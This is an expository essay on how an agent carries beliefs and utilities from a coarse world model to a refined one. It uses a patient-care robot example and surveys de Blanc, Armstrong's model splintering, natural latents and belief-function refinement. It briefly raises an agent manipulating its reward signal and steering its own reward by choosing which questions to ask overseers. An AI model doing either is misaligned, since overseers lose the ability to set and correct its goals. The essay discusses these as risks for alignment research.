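# Carrying beliefs and preferences from a coarse world model to a refined one

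## What changes when a world model is refined

In decision theory, an agent that plans ahead usually models the situations it might bring about as a finite list of states, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. It assigns each state a probability under each available action and a utility, which measures how desirable the state is. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Any such list leaves out some distinctions. For example, a weather model with the states "rain" and "dry" has no entry for drizzle, though most of the time this doesn't matter. But when the agent learns that one of its states was really several, it needs probabilities and utilities for the new states and has them only for the old ones.

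De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, raised the question for artificial agents. A programmer can write a utility function by hand only over a model that the programmer understands. But an agent stuck with that model would not be very capable, so a useful agent will upgrade or replace it. Its utility function may then refer to states that the new model does not contain. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits him with the first definition of the problem. One way to avoid it is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the model, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent. This did not satisfy de Blanc, because the people who build an agent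 care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He proposed composing the old utility function with a map from new states to old ones.

### Two models and the map between them

Take a robot that looks after one patient. Its model has three states: the patient is calm, the patient is distressed, or a nurse is attending. The robot can talk to the patient, give a dose of medicine, or call the nurse.

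| Action | Calm (utility 1) | Distressed (utility 0) | Nurse attending (utility 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Give medicine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Call the nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

So the robot gives the medicine. It then acquires a better model, in which a calm patient is either content or sedated. We call the original three-state model coarse and the new four-state model refined. Both describe the same ward, but the refined model adds the distinction between content and sedated patients to those already in the coarse model.

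The projection map, q, sends each refined state to the coarse state that contains it: q(content) = calm, q(sedated) = calm, and each of the other two states maps to itself. A cell is the set of refined states that q sends to one coarse state, so {content, sedated} is the cell of "calm". Evidence theory, a branch of uncertain reasoning that has studied refinement since the 1970s, uses the word *frame* for the set of mutually exclusive possibilities that a model distinguishes. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives the standard definition: one frame refines another if the elements of the coarser frame correspond one to one to the blocks of a partition of the finer frame. This means that the cells do not overlap and together cover the finer frame. Denœux also stresses, following Glenn Shafer, that a frame is subjective and reflects what someone knows at the time.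 For example, a list of possible diagnoses contains the diseases known when it was written, and later knowledge may refine or extend it.

Probabilities are easy to carry from the refined model to the coarse one. The probability of "calm" is the probability of "content" plus the probability of "sedated", and in general P(c) is the sum of P'(x) over all refined states x with q(x) = c. The agent needs to go the other way, using a lift. A lift is a rule that takes probabilities or utilities on the coarse model and returns probabilities or utilities on the refined one. It is conservative if summing the refined probabilities within each cell gives back the original coarse probabilities. This is a natural requirement, but it does not determine a unique lift.

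The coarse model does not fully determine the probabilities and utilities in the refined one. Suppose the coarse model has n states and the refined model has N. A probability distribution over N states has N − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The coarse distribution fixes n − 1 of them, which leaves N − n open for every action, or k − 1 for each cell with k members. For the robot, this leaves one open number per action, which is how much of the probability of "calm" belongs to "content". For calling the nurse, that number must be 0 because "calm" has probability 0. For talking, the probability of "content" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and for the medicine anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Utilities are less constrained, since they need not sum to anything. If the two unsplit states keep their old utilities, the refined model still needs utilities for "content" and "sedated".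 Whether the old value of 1 for "calm" constrains them at all depends on what the designer meant by it.

Engineers have also found that a coarse model's probabilities don't fully determine those of a refined one. Chang and Fung (2013), in *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks*, worked with networks of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on its neighbours. In their example, a military observer first asks only whether a vehicle is present and later wants to know whether it is a tank or a truck. The probabilities of "tank" and "truck" must sum to the old probability of "vehicle", but they need not be equal, so somebody has to judge how to divide it. Chang and Fung try one judgement that splits "vehicle" into tank and truck at one to four, whatever kind of military unit is in the area, and another that lets the split depend on the unit. With a type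 A unit nearby, the probability of a vehicle is 0.8. The fixed ratio gives 0.16 for a tank and 0.64 for a truck, while the other judgement gives 0.3 and 0.5. Both are conservative, since they preserve the total of 0.8, but the second makes the probability of a tank nearly twice as high.

The freedom extends beyond the split to the probabilities that depend on it. On good terrain, a vehicle shows a certain feature with probability 0.45. Under the one-to-four split, tanks and trucks may show that feature with any pair of probabilities whose weighted average is 0.45, such as 0.45 for both, or 0.85 for tanks and 0.35 for trucks. All of these pairs fit the old network exactly. Chang and Fung therefore describe refinement as adding information to a model and coarsening as removing it. The same applies to the care robot's actions. The share of calm patients who are sedated need not be the same after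 a conversation as after a dose, and probably is not.

### Refinement, expansion and replacement

Improving a model can mean splitting its existing states, adding new ones, or both. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of a person deciding whether to see tonight's film at the local cinema. The person considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four possibilities. Realising that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow splits each of the four in two, which is called refinement. Realising that the film might be a drama adds two possibilities that none of the original four contained. This is called expansion, and it shows that the original list was not exhaustive. Realising both at once combines refinement and expansion. A refinement can also be partial. If only the French dialogue varied in difficulty,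 the German possibilities would not be split.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), in discussing the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, formally distinguishes refinement from expansion by what happens to the underlying space. Refinement keeps the space but lets the agent tell more events apart, while expansion makes the space itself larger. The projection map q therefore has a value for every new state after a refinement, but lacks one for at least one state after an expansion. If the care robot discovers that the patient may have left the ward, no coarse state contains that possibility, so the coarse model gives no total for a lift to divide.

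The line between refinement and expansion is less sharp than this suggests. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, imagines someone holding a wrapped book who thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. The person may notice that poems come in verse or in prose, which splits one state, as "calm" splits for the robot. They may notice that the book could be a paperback or a hardback, which splits both. Or they may think of short stories for the first time, which looks like expansion. But if the original list had included a catch-all state, "something other than a novel or poems", that state would already have covered short stories, and the discovery would be a refinement. Many philosophers reject catch-all states because they see no principled way to give them a probability; de Canson argues that this is no reason to do without them. Either way, a catch-all in the robot's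 model would also need a utility, and it is hard to see how a designer could score "anything else" with much confidence.

Replacement is a more drastic change, in which the new model has no clean map back to the old one. De Blanc's example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. *Model-based Utility Functions*, also from 2011, studies agents that learn their own environment models and gives a more everyday example. A utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise is useless if no variable in the learned model matches John Smith or his health. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list ontological crises among the open problems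 in the theory of agents, and note that models at different levels of description do not match perfectly even when nobody has made a mistake.

Replacement can also leave a refinement problem. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that maximises the amount of diamond. Its model treats carbon atoms as basic objects and diamond as carbon bonded to four other carbons. The agent then discovers nuclear physics. The commonsense response is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, though the article reports no candidate formula for getting an agent to do so. Even if the agent does, "carbon" now covers both carbon-12 and carbon-14, which form the same bonds but differ by two neutrons, and the agent has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article treats this as a question of value, which seems right because the agent could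 know everything about the two isotopes and still not have the answer.

Steele and Stefánsson go further and hold that all growth in awareness is best seen as replacement, because a person's understanding of the old propositions changes when the list of propositions does. On that view, an exact q is an idealisation. For the care robot, we stipulate that q is exact, so the patients whom the old model classed as calm are exactly those whom the new model classes as content or sedated. This makes refinement the easiest kind of model change, since it keeps every old distinction and provides an exact map back to the old model. If a lift goes wrong even here, there is little reason to trust it where the map is only approximate.

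### Weights on sets of states

Under ordinary probability, the robot must assign some number to "content", but it can withhold one under evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Shafer developed in 1976. A mass function assigns sets of states weights that sum to 1. In *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, Pichon (2025) interprets the mass m(A) as the probability of knowing only that the true state lies in A.

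Denœux illustrates the idea with a murder. The suspects are Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports seeing a man, but the witness is drunk 20% of the time, and the report is then worthless. The evidence puts mass 0.8 on {Peter, John} and mass 0.2 on all three suspects together. Two numbers summarise what this implies for any event:

- The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets that lie inside it.
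- The plausibility of an event is the total mass of the sets that share at least one member with it.

The proposition that the murderer is a man has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1. For Peter alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1, since the testimony neither singles him out nor counts against him. For Mary, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.2.

The credal set contains every probability distribution that keeps each event between its belief and its plausibility. Each member results from dividing every mass among the states in the set that carries it. For example, one member gives the 0.8 to Peter and the 0.2 to Mary, and another gives everything to John. (Denœux regards the credal set as a formal device and does not think that one of its members is the agent's true opinion.) An act has an expected utility under each distribution in the credal set. The smallest is its lower expected utility,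 which equals the sum of each mass times the worst utility in the set that carries it. The largest is its upper expected utility, which is computed the same way with the best utility in each set.

For example, Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio, so red has mass 1/3 and {black, yellow} has mass 2/3. If a prize is worth 1 and no prize 0, the lower and upper expected utilities are both 1/3 for a bet on red, and 0 and 2/3 for a bet on black. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. Ranking bets by lower expected utility produces both choices, since red has 1/3 against 0 for black, and "black or yellow" has 2/3 against 1/3 for "red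 or yellow".

For the medicine, the care robot can assign mass 0.9 to {content, sedated} and 0.1 to {distressed}. Belief in "content" is then 0, its plausibility is 0.9, and the credal set contains every way of splitting the 0.9 between "content" and "sedated".

### Which numbers are missing

Under any action, the calm cell contributes this much to expected utility in the refined model:

P'(content) × U'(content) + P'(sedated) × U'(sedated)

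Sometimes only the probabilities are missing. The designer has scored both contentment and sedation, but nobody has recorded how often the medicine produces each. The example of tanks and trucks has the same problem, and credal sets suit it well. If "content" is worth 1 and "sedated" is worth a smaller number s, the medicine's expected utility is between 0.9s and 0.9, and observing more patients would narrow that range.

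In other cases only the utilities are missing. The hospital has good data on how often the medicine sedates, but the designer assigned a utility to "calm" without considering sedation. Carbon-14 is another example. De Blanc ends his paper by suggesting a similar problem, in which one might give an agent a single model with utilities for some of the states and have it generalise to the rest. More observation does not help, because counting sedated patients does not show what utility to assign to sedation. The robot could ask its designer. *Ontology identification* considers that remedy for the diamond maximiser but points out that "programmer" is itself a concept in the agent's model, and the agent may be unable to find it in the new model.

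The robot that has just distinguished content patients from sedated ones has neither probabilities nor values for the two new outcomes. Each term in the formula is then a product of two unknowns, and what the robot should do can depend on either. Suppose talking can produce only contentment, worth 1, and the medicine can produce only sedation, worth s. Talking is still worth 0.6, and the medicine is worth 0.9s, so the medicine remains the better choice only if s is more than two thirds.

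## Composing the old utility function with a map between the models

The simplest way to supply the missing utilities is to give each refined state the utility of the coarse state that contains it, so U'(x) = U(q(x)). We call this the pulled-back utility. For the care robot, "content" and "sedated" both have utility 1, as "calm" did, and the other two states keep their old utilities.

### The case for keeping the old utility

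Once we have q, there is nothing left to choose. The missing probabilities also stop mattering. Under any action, the expected utility in the refined model is

Σₓ P'(x) U(q(x)) = Σ_c U(c) × (total of P' over the cell of c) = Σ_c U(c) P(c)

The first step groups the refined states by cell, and the second uses the fact that a conservative lift preserves each cell's total. So every action keeps the expected utility it had before. The medicine, for example, is still worth 0.9 whether it sedates nobody or everybody. The refinement therefore never reverses an old preference. (If the better model also shows that the medicine calms only half the patients, the ranking can change, but that is an ordinary response to new evidence.)

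Only the pulled-back utility preserves every expected utility however the probability divides within the cells. Suppose we gave "sedated" some value s other than 1. An action certain to leave the patient sedated had an expected utility of 1 in the coarse model but would now have s. The same argument works for any state in any cell. If the robot later splits "sedated" into light and heavy sedation, pulling back through the intermediate model gives the same utilities as pulling back directly from the coarsest model to the finest.

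This stability matters to a designer because an agent that revised its preferences whenever it noticed a new distinction could drift a long way without anyone approving any of the steps. With the pulled-back utility, the designer can still predict what the agent will aim for, however often it refines its model. The drawback is that the robot becomes indifferent between a content patient and a sedated one. That indifference is correct if the designer meant every calm patient to have utility 1, but Colthurst objects that such a number may only be an average over the kinds of patient it covers.

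### Fitting a map to two models

All of this takes the map q as given. De Blanc wanted a procedure that would find q using only the two models. Before anyone switched the agent on, it would translate the programmer's utility function to every other model the agent might adopt.

His procedure applies to finite state models, whose states the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ contains the probability of each next state given the current one. An output matrix A contains the probability of each observation given the state. Both models must share the same actions and observations, which are the only basis for comparing them because the names of the states carry no information.

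The map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by that distribution. If φ maps each new state to a single old state with probability 1, it is an ordinary projection map and the result is the pulled-back utility.

De Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the models. If the models differ only in the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to that matching. The second requirement is the useful one because he expects models of the same reality to resemble each other.

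To measure how well φ does this, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He then borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where two models are bisimilar if each can simulate the other. For example, to predict the result of an action in the new model, we translate the new state into old states with φ, apply the old model's transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to the new model's own transition matrix, T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations.

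The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖r) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/r(i)). It is zero when the distributions p and r are equal, and large when r gives little probability to something that p makes likely. De Blanc adds up the divergences between matching columns of the matrices, and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

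(The output terms above follow his prose because his displayed formula multiplies the output matrices by both maps, which their dimensions do not allow.) He searches for the minimum by hill-climbing, which starts from random matrices and makes small changes that reduce the total until no small change does. The search can stop at a local optimum, even though a quite different pair of maps would do better.

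De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five locations. The hill-climbing program found several local optima, and the best result of 10 runs was as follows.

| New location | Old location under φ | New utility |
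|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left end | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 |
| Middle | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 |
| Right end | Right end | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc says someone might instead choose the fourth location, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought, but he finds that less plausible.

The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same φ would give the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the middle location a utility of about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from how well the old states predict what happens in the middle of the corridor. The criterion doesn't involve utility, so it can't show whether standing in the middle is half as good.

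The corridor is also not a strict refinement, since the middle location belongs to no single old one. De Blanc describes the round trip between the models as close to the identity in both directions. Every old location returns to itself with probability at least 0.85 after a trip to the new model and back, but the new middle location returns to itself with probability only 0.276 after the reverse trip. Some loss on the reverse trip is unavoidable, because four states cannot encode five. In an exact refinement, the trip from old to new and back can be perfect, and then φ⁻¹ is a conservative lift.

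De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or an agent whose sensors change.

### When several reward functions fit the old model

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a more general formalism in *“Generalised” models*, where a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. In a model of a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature. An environment is a combination of feature values that the model allows, and the distribution encodes the ideal gas law. A refinement might distinguish between kinds of molecule, so a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Each old environment corresponds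 to one or more new ones, and q maps each new environment back to the old one.

Armstrong places two conditions on the distributions. No set of old environments may have a higher probability than the corresponding set of new environments, and no set of new environments may have a higher probability than the corresponding old set. For a refinement, these conditions together give each coarse state the same probability as its cell, which is the condition for a lift to be conservative. Correcting the probabilities is a separate step, called an improvement. Armstrong says most model changes are refinements followed by improvements, though he lists the poor integration of improvements as one weakness of his formalism.

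He calls a translated reward function a refactoring. A reward function plays the role of a utility function here. A refactoring must give each new environment the reward of the old environment that q assigns to it. If q covers every new environment, the pulled-back utility is the only refactoring. But q may cover only some of them, because better models often allow combinations of features that the old one lacked. A refactoring can give any reward to the environments that q doesn't cover.

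Armstrong illustrates this with rubes and bleggs, an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark when the lights go out, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. A robot has learned to count rubes in a factory where these features always go together. Many reward functions fit everything it has seen, including a strange one that subtracts a point for redness. Armstrong's slides then introduce a red, dark, furry egg, which has features of both.

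| Points awarded for each object | Rube | Blegg | Red, dark, furry egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if a cube | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if a cube, plus ½ if smooth, plus ½ if dark, minus 1 if red | 1 | 0 | −½ |

Armstrong says that a refinement splinters the reward function when there are several reasonable ways to refactor the function and they disagree. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, he distinguishes the splintering of a model, where its concepts break down in a new model, from the splintering of a value defined on those concepts. A commenter on the post relates splintering to underspecification in machine learning, where one training procedure can return many predictors that perform about equally well.

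The word "reasonable" is needed to exclude contrived reward functions. For example, a reward function could count every red object except one particular cube that arrived this morning. The cube is a perfect rube, but it was not in the old environments, so this function is technically a refactoring too. If we allowed such functions, almost any new object would splinter almost any reward function. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which one can express simply in terms of the new features and the old reward.

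He does not define "simply". One candidate is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but that length depends on the features the program starts with. A rule about temperature may look simple when temperature is a feature but complicated when the feature is deviation from a standard temperature. He also doesn't say how large a disagreement must be to count. Sometimes the right extension is not simple. One reader imagined a factory that keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave those two alone, which requires the kind of exception that naturalness rules out.

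Data can help decide which features to consider. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Filan that his group studied images with one handwritten digit above another. The label is "zero" if both digits are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to get every label right. If the program then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ, and it can offer one interpretation of the label based on each digit. The images still don't show which interpretation the designer wanted.

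There may also be no single right way to carry a concept into the refined model. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which became one concept in physics and another in the study of how hot or cold people feel. He thinks that how easily human values can be extended is mainly an experimental question, since no theory shows that extending them must succeed or must fail.

The more that natural refactorings disagree, the more cautious Armstrong wants the agent to become. He proposes to measure the disagreement by comparing the average reward the agent could get by pursuing each candidate reward function separately with the most it could get by pursuing a weighted mixture of them all.

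Suppose every calm patient in the care robot designer's examples was content. The examples then do not determine whether sedation is worth 1 or 0. Suppose also, as before, that talking produces only contentment and the medicine only sedation. If sedation is worth 1, the robot does best by giving the medicine, which yields 0.9. If sedation is worth 0, it does best by talking, which yields 0.6. With equal weights, these average 0.75. The best action for the mixture is talking, which yields 0.6, so the gap is 0.15. If one action were best under both values, the gap would be zero, and the robot could act without settling what sedation is worth.

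The case depends on treating "sedated" as outside the designer's examples. If the coarse state "calm" already covered sedated patients, both kinds of patient are worth 1, so there is only one refactoring and no warning follows. The agent therefore has to look for disagreement relative to the examples that people labelled. Armstrong recommends this for another reason too. Suppose a robot trained on red cubes and blue eggs models only colour, and it extends "count red objects" to a wider environment. If it notices shapes afterwards, it will keep counting red objects. If it had gone back to the training examples, it would have found that "count cubes" fits them equally well.

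When the agent finds a disagreement, it can give more weight to the less favourable interpretations. Worst-case choice over reward functions is the extreme form of this. The agent can also ask people, ideally with a question whose answer would distinguish between the interpretations. But Armstrong points out that a sufficiently capable agent could predict the answer to each question, and so choose its own reward by choosing what to ask.

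One commenter objected that Armstrong had conflated problems caused by a shift in the data with problems caused by a learning system changing its own features. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may learn to sort by colour and then fail on a white cat, although its features and model haven't changed. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies work for both. The commenter agreed that they often do once the problem has occurred, but said that prevention differs. One can control the environment or detect unusual inputs in the first case, and restrict how the system changes its features in the second. Armstrong places all of these cases on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in fundamental physics. The commenter's distinction seems worth keeping for refinement, because the robot can discover sedation without anything on the ward changing.

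### Finding the map in a learned model

If an agent learned its new model from data, nobody has labelled the model's states, and it may be unclear whether any of them correspond to the old concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a map must exist. In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that explain observations using latent variables, which neither agent observes directly. We can treat Alice's model as the old one and Bob's as the new one. The conditions are meant to guarantee that Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, and that function would be q.

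The guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, the models must make the same predictions about some pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about others. Second, each agent's latent variable must account for the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂, so that the two are independent once we know its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls.

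They then show that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that each of X₁ and X₂ alone determines its value. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any small region of the container is enough to estimate the temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated regions are approximately independent given the temperature.

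Any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable, because nothing else connects them. If each observation alone reveals Alice's variable, that information is shared, so Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, since the two observations are independent given either one. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is redundancy.

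The first half of the argument requires only that Alice's variable be redundant and that Bob's mediate, so it can apply to a refinement even when the old variable is not a natural latent. Suppose a camera and a heart monitor each reveal whether the care robot's patient is calm. Sedation slows both speech and pulse, so the two records remain correlated even among calm patients. "Calm or distressed" therefore does not mediate between the records and is not a natural latent. But it is still redundant, so any new variable that does mediate between them must determine whether the patient is calm. The robot can work out q by checking, for each new state, whether that state predicts a camera record of a calm patient.

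Real observations satisfy these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for error, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The majority result of one batch usually matches that of the other, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

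Wentworth and Lorell had earlier allowed natural latents to contain random noise, which gave weaker guarantees. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they tried to prove that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one with comparable error also exists. One step of that proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two observations are otherwise unrelated. A designer may also care about something that only one source of evidence reveals, such as a feeling that the patient reports but no instrument detects. The theorem then does not guarantee that the new model contains it. Even where q exists and recovers the old concept, the old utility may not suit everything that falls under that concept.

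Human feedback can supply some of the missing information about value. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person values an outcome by adding up the values of its features, each weighted by how strongly it is present. The AI's learned model may use different features. If a linear map turns the AI's features into the person's, every outcome's value is also a weighted sum of the AI's features. This is a linear version of composing the old utility function with a map. The AI can fit the weights to the person's feedback, so nobody has to write the map down.

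The translation has to fit what the person believes as well as what is true. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching the video sometimes rewarded it for a grasp that never happened. If the AI knows they believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping. Similarly, a designer who praises a video of a sedated patient may think the patient is content, and the care robot should then attribute the praise to contentment. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the value of every possible outcome if the person's beliefs across all the observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. If no video leads the designer to believe a patient is sedated, the feedback doesn't determine the value of sedation.

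## What evidence theory proves about refining a frame

The map q specifies which refined states make up each coarse state, but not how to divide a coarse state's probability among them. In evidence theory, the agent can carry its beliefs into the refined model without dividing that probability, and then add any evidence it has about the new distinctions. Several theorems establish when this works. They concern only beliefs, so the agent doesn't need utilities until it has to choose an action.

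### Refinings and the vacuous extension

Shafer described refinement with a map ρ, called a refining, that runs in the opposite direction to q. For any set A of coarse states, ρ(A) is the set of refined states that q sends into A. So ρ({calm}) = {content, sedated}, the cell of "calm". Kruse, Nauck and Klawonn (2013), in *Reasoning with Mass Distributions*, require the cells to be non-empty and to partition the refined frame, as before, and ρ(A) to be the union of the cells of the coarse states in A. These conditions ensure that logical relations carry over. For example, ρ(A ∩ B) = ρ(A) ∩ ρ(B), and ρ(A) lies inside ρ(B) exactly when A lies inside B. So anything the robot deduced from its coarse propositions still follows. But the refined frame also has sets that match no coarse set. The robot's three coarse states form 8 sets and its four refined states form 16, so half of the refined sets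 are new, including {content}.

The vacuous extension moves each mass from a coarse set to its image under ρ:

m↑(B) = m(A) if B = ρ(A) for some coarse set A, and 0 otherwise

For the medicine, this gives the masses the robot used earlier, 0.9 on {content, sedated} and 0.1 on {distressed}. *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory* (Cuzzolin, 2018) gives an equivalent formula for belief. The belief in a refined set B is the largest coarse belief in any set A whose image lies inside B. For {content}, the only such A is the empty set, so the belief is 0. For {content, distressed}, the A with the largest belief is {distressed}, so the belief is 0.1.

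To coarsen a belief function, the agent gives each coarse set A the belief that the refined model gives to ρ(A). Coarsening a vacuous extension recovers the original belief function exactly. The refined belief in ρ(A) is the sum of the masses m(A′) for which ρ(A′) lies inside ρ(A), and this happens only when A′ lies inside A, so the sum is the original belief in A. The vacuous extension is therefore a conservative lift. Many other lifts are also conservative, and preferring the vacuous extension because it is the least committed requires a further principle.

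### What coarsening loses

Starting from a refined belief function, coarsening and then extending usually does not return the original. A refined set B may have no exact counterpart in the coarse frame, but it has two approximations:

- The inner reduction of B contains the coarse states whose whole cell lies inside B.
- The outer reduction of B contains the coarse states whose cell shares at least one member with B.

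Suppose a blood test shows that the patient is not sedated, and the robot can see that no nurse is there. The evidence supports B = {content, distressed}, whose inner reduction is {distressed} and whose outer reduction is {calm, distressed}. If the mass moved to the inner reduction, the robot would conclude that the patient is distressed when the patient may well be content. Coarsening therefore moves each mass to the outer reduction. If the robot returns to the refined frame, the mass moves to {content, sedated, distressed}, and the blood test result is lost. Denœux points out that the round trip always moves a mass to a set at least as large as the one it came from, so it can lose information but never add any.

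Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli (2013), in *Propagation of Belief Functions*, identify a case in which coarsening a belief function to a partition and extending it back recovers the original. This happens when the partition carries the belief function, meaning that all of the function's mass lies on unions of the partition's blocks. The coarse model is therefore an adequate record of the robot's beliefs only as long as none of its evidence separates content patients from sedated ones.

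### Combining evidence from different frames

An agent's evidence may come on several frames at once. In Denœux's example, one sensor in a car can detect whether an object is a pedestrian, while another distinguishes two-wheeled from four-wheeled vehicles. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine independent evidence, needs both mass functions on one frame because it works with intersections:

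m(C) = (1 / (1 − κ)) × Σ m₁(A) m₂(B), summed over all pairs with A ∩ B = C

Here κ is the sum of the products m₁(A) m₂(B) over all pairs of sets A and B that have no member in common. Dividing by 1 − κ makes the masses sum to 1 again after those contradictory pairs are excluded.

Shafer's theory works within a family of compatible frames, which guarantees a suitable frame. Every partition of a frame gives a coarser frame in the family, and every pair of frames has a common refinement. For any state and any number, the family also contains a refinement that splits the state into that many parts, so it has no finest frame. Among the common refinements of several frames, exactly one is minimal, and all the others refine it. Each state of the minimal refinement is the intersection of one cell from each frame. *Probabilistic Argumentation and Information Algebras of Probability Potentials* (2018)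 describes this structure as a join-semilattice, an ordering in which any two members have a least upper bound, in this case their minimal common refinement.

Fung and Chong (2013), in *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning*, give an example with a die. One sensor reports only whether a throw is odd or even, and the other only whether it is small (1 to 3) or large (4 to 6). The minimal common refinement has four states: {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 6} and {5}. Over a long series of throws, the first sensor reports odd half the time. Over another series, the second reports small half the time. Fung and Chong extend both results to the six faces. The first result puts 0.5 on each of {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and the second puts 0.5 on each of {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Dempster's rule then gives 0.25 to each of the four intersections.

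They object that this makes the probability of a 2 exactly 0.25, which the sensor reports don't establish. The same reports could come from a die that lands only on 1 and 4, equally often, and never shows a 2, or from one that lands only on 2 and 5, equally often, and shows a 2 half the time. The false precision comes from the combination, which multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 as if oddness and size were unrelated. The vacuous extension isn't at fault, since the extended masses allow for both dice. Fung and Chong say the evidence violates the combination rule's independence requirement, because both series of throws, though separate, come from one die.

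It also matters whether the agent combines its evidence before or after coarsening. Suppose the blood test rules out sedation, a questionnaire rules out contentment, and no nurse is present. In the refined frame, the evidence supports {content, distressed} and {sedated, distressed}, whose intersection is {distressed}. In the coarse frame, both sets become {calm, distressed}, so the robot can't tell that the patient is distressed. According to Cuzzolin, the order makes no difference if, for every pair of sets A and B that carry mass, the outer reduction of A ∩ B equals the intersection of their outer reductions. Shenoy and colleagues use a related condition to reduce the computation Dempster's rule requires, which grows exponentially with the size of the frame (20 states form over a million sets).

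So if the robot combined its evidence in the coarse frame and kept only the result, no lift of that result can recover what the separate reports implied about sedation. The robot has to go back to the reports, much as Armstrong wanted an agent to go back to its labelled examples.

Conditioning on a set E is a special case of Dempster's rule in which the new evidence puts mass 1 on E. Each old mass moves to the part of its set that lies inside E. If the robot has given the medicine and then learns that the patient is not sedated, the whole 0.9 on {content, sedated} moves to {content}. Kruse and colleagues contrast this with a stricter rule that discards any mass whose set is not entirely inside E. That rule would discard the 0.9 and leave the robot certain that the patient is distressed, which seems plainly wrong here.

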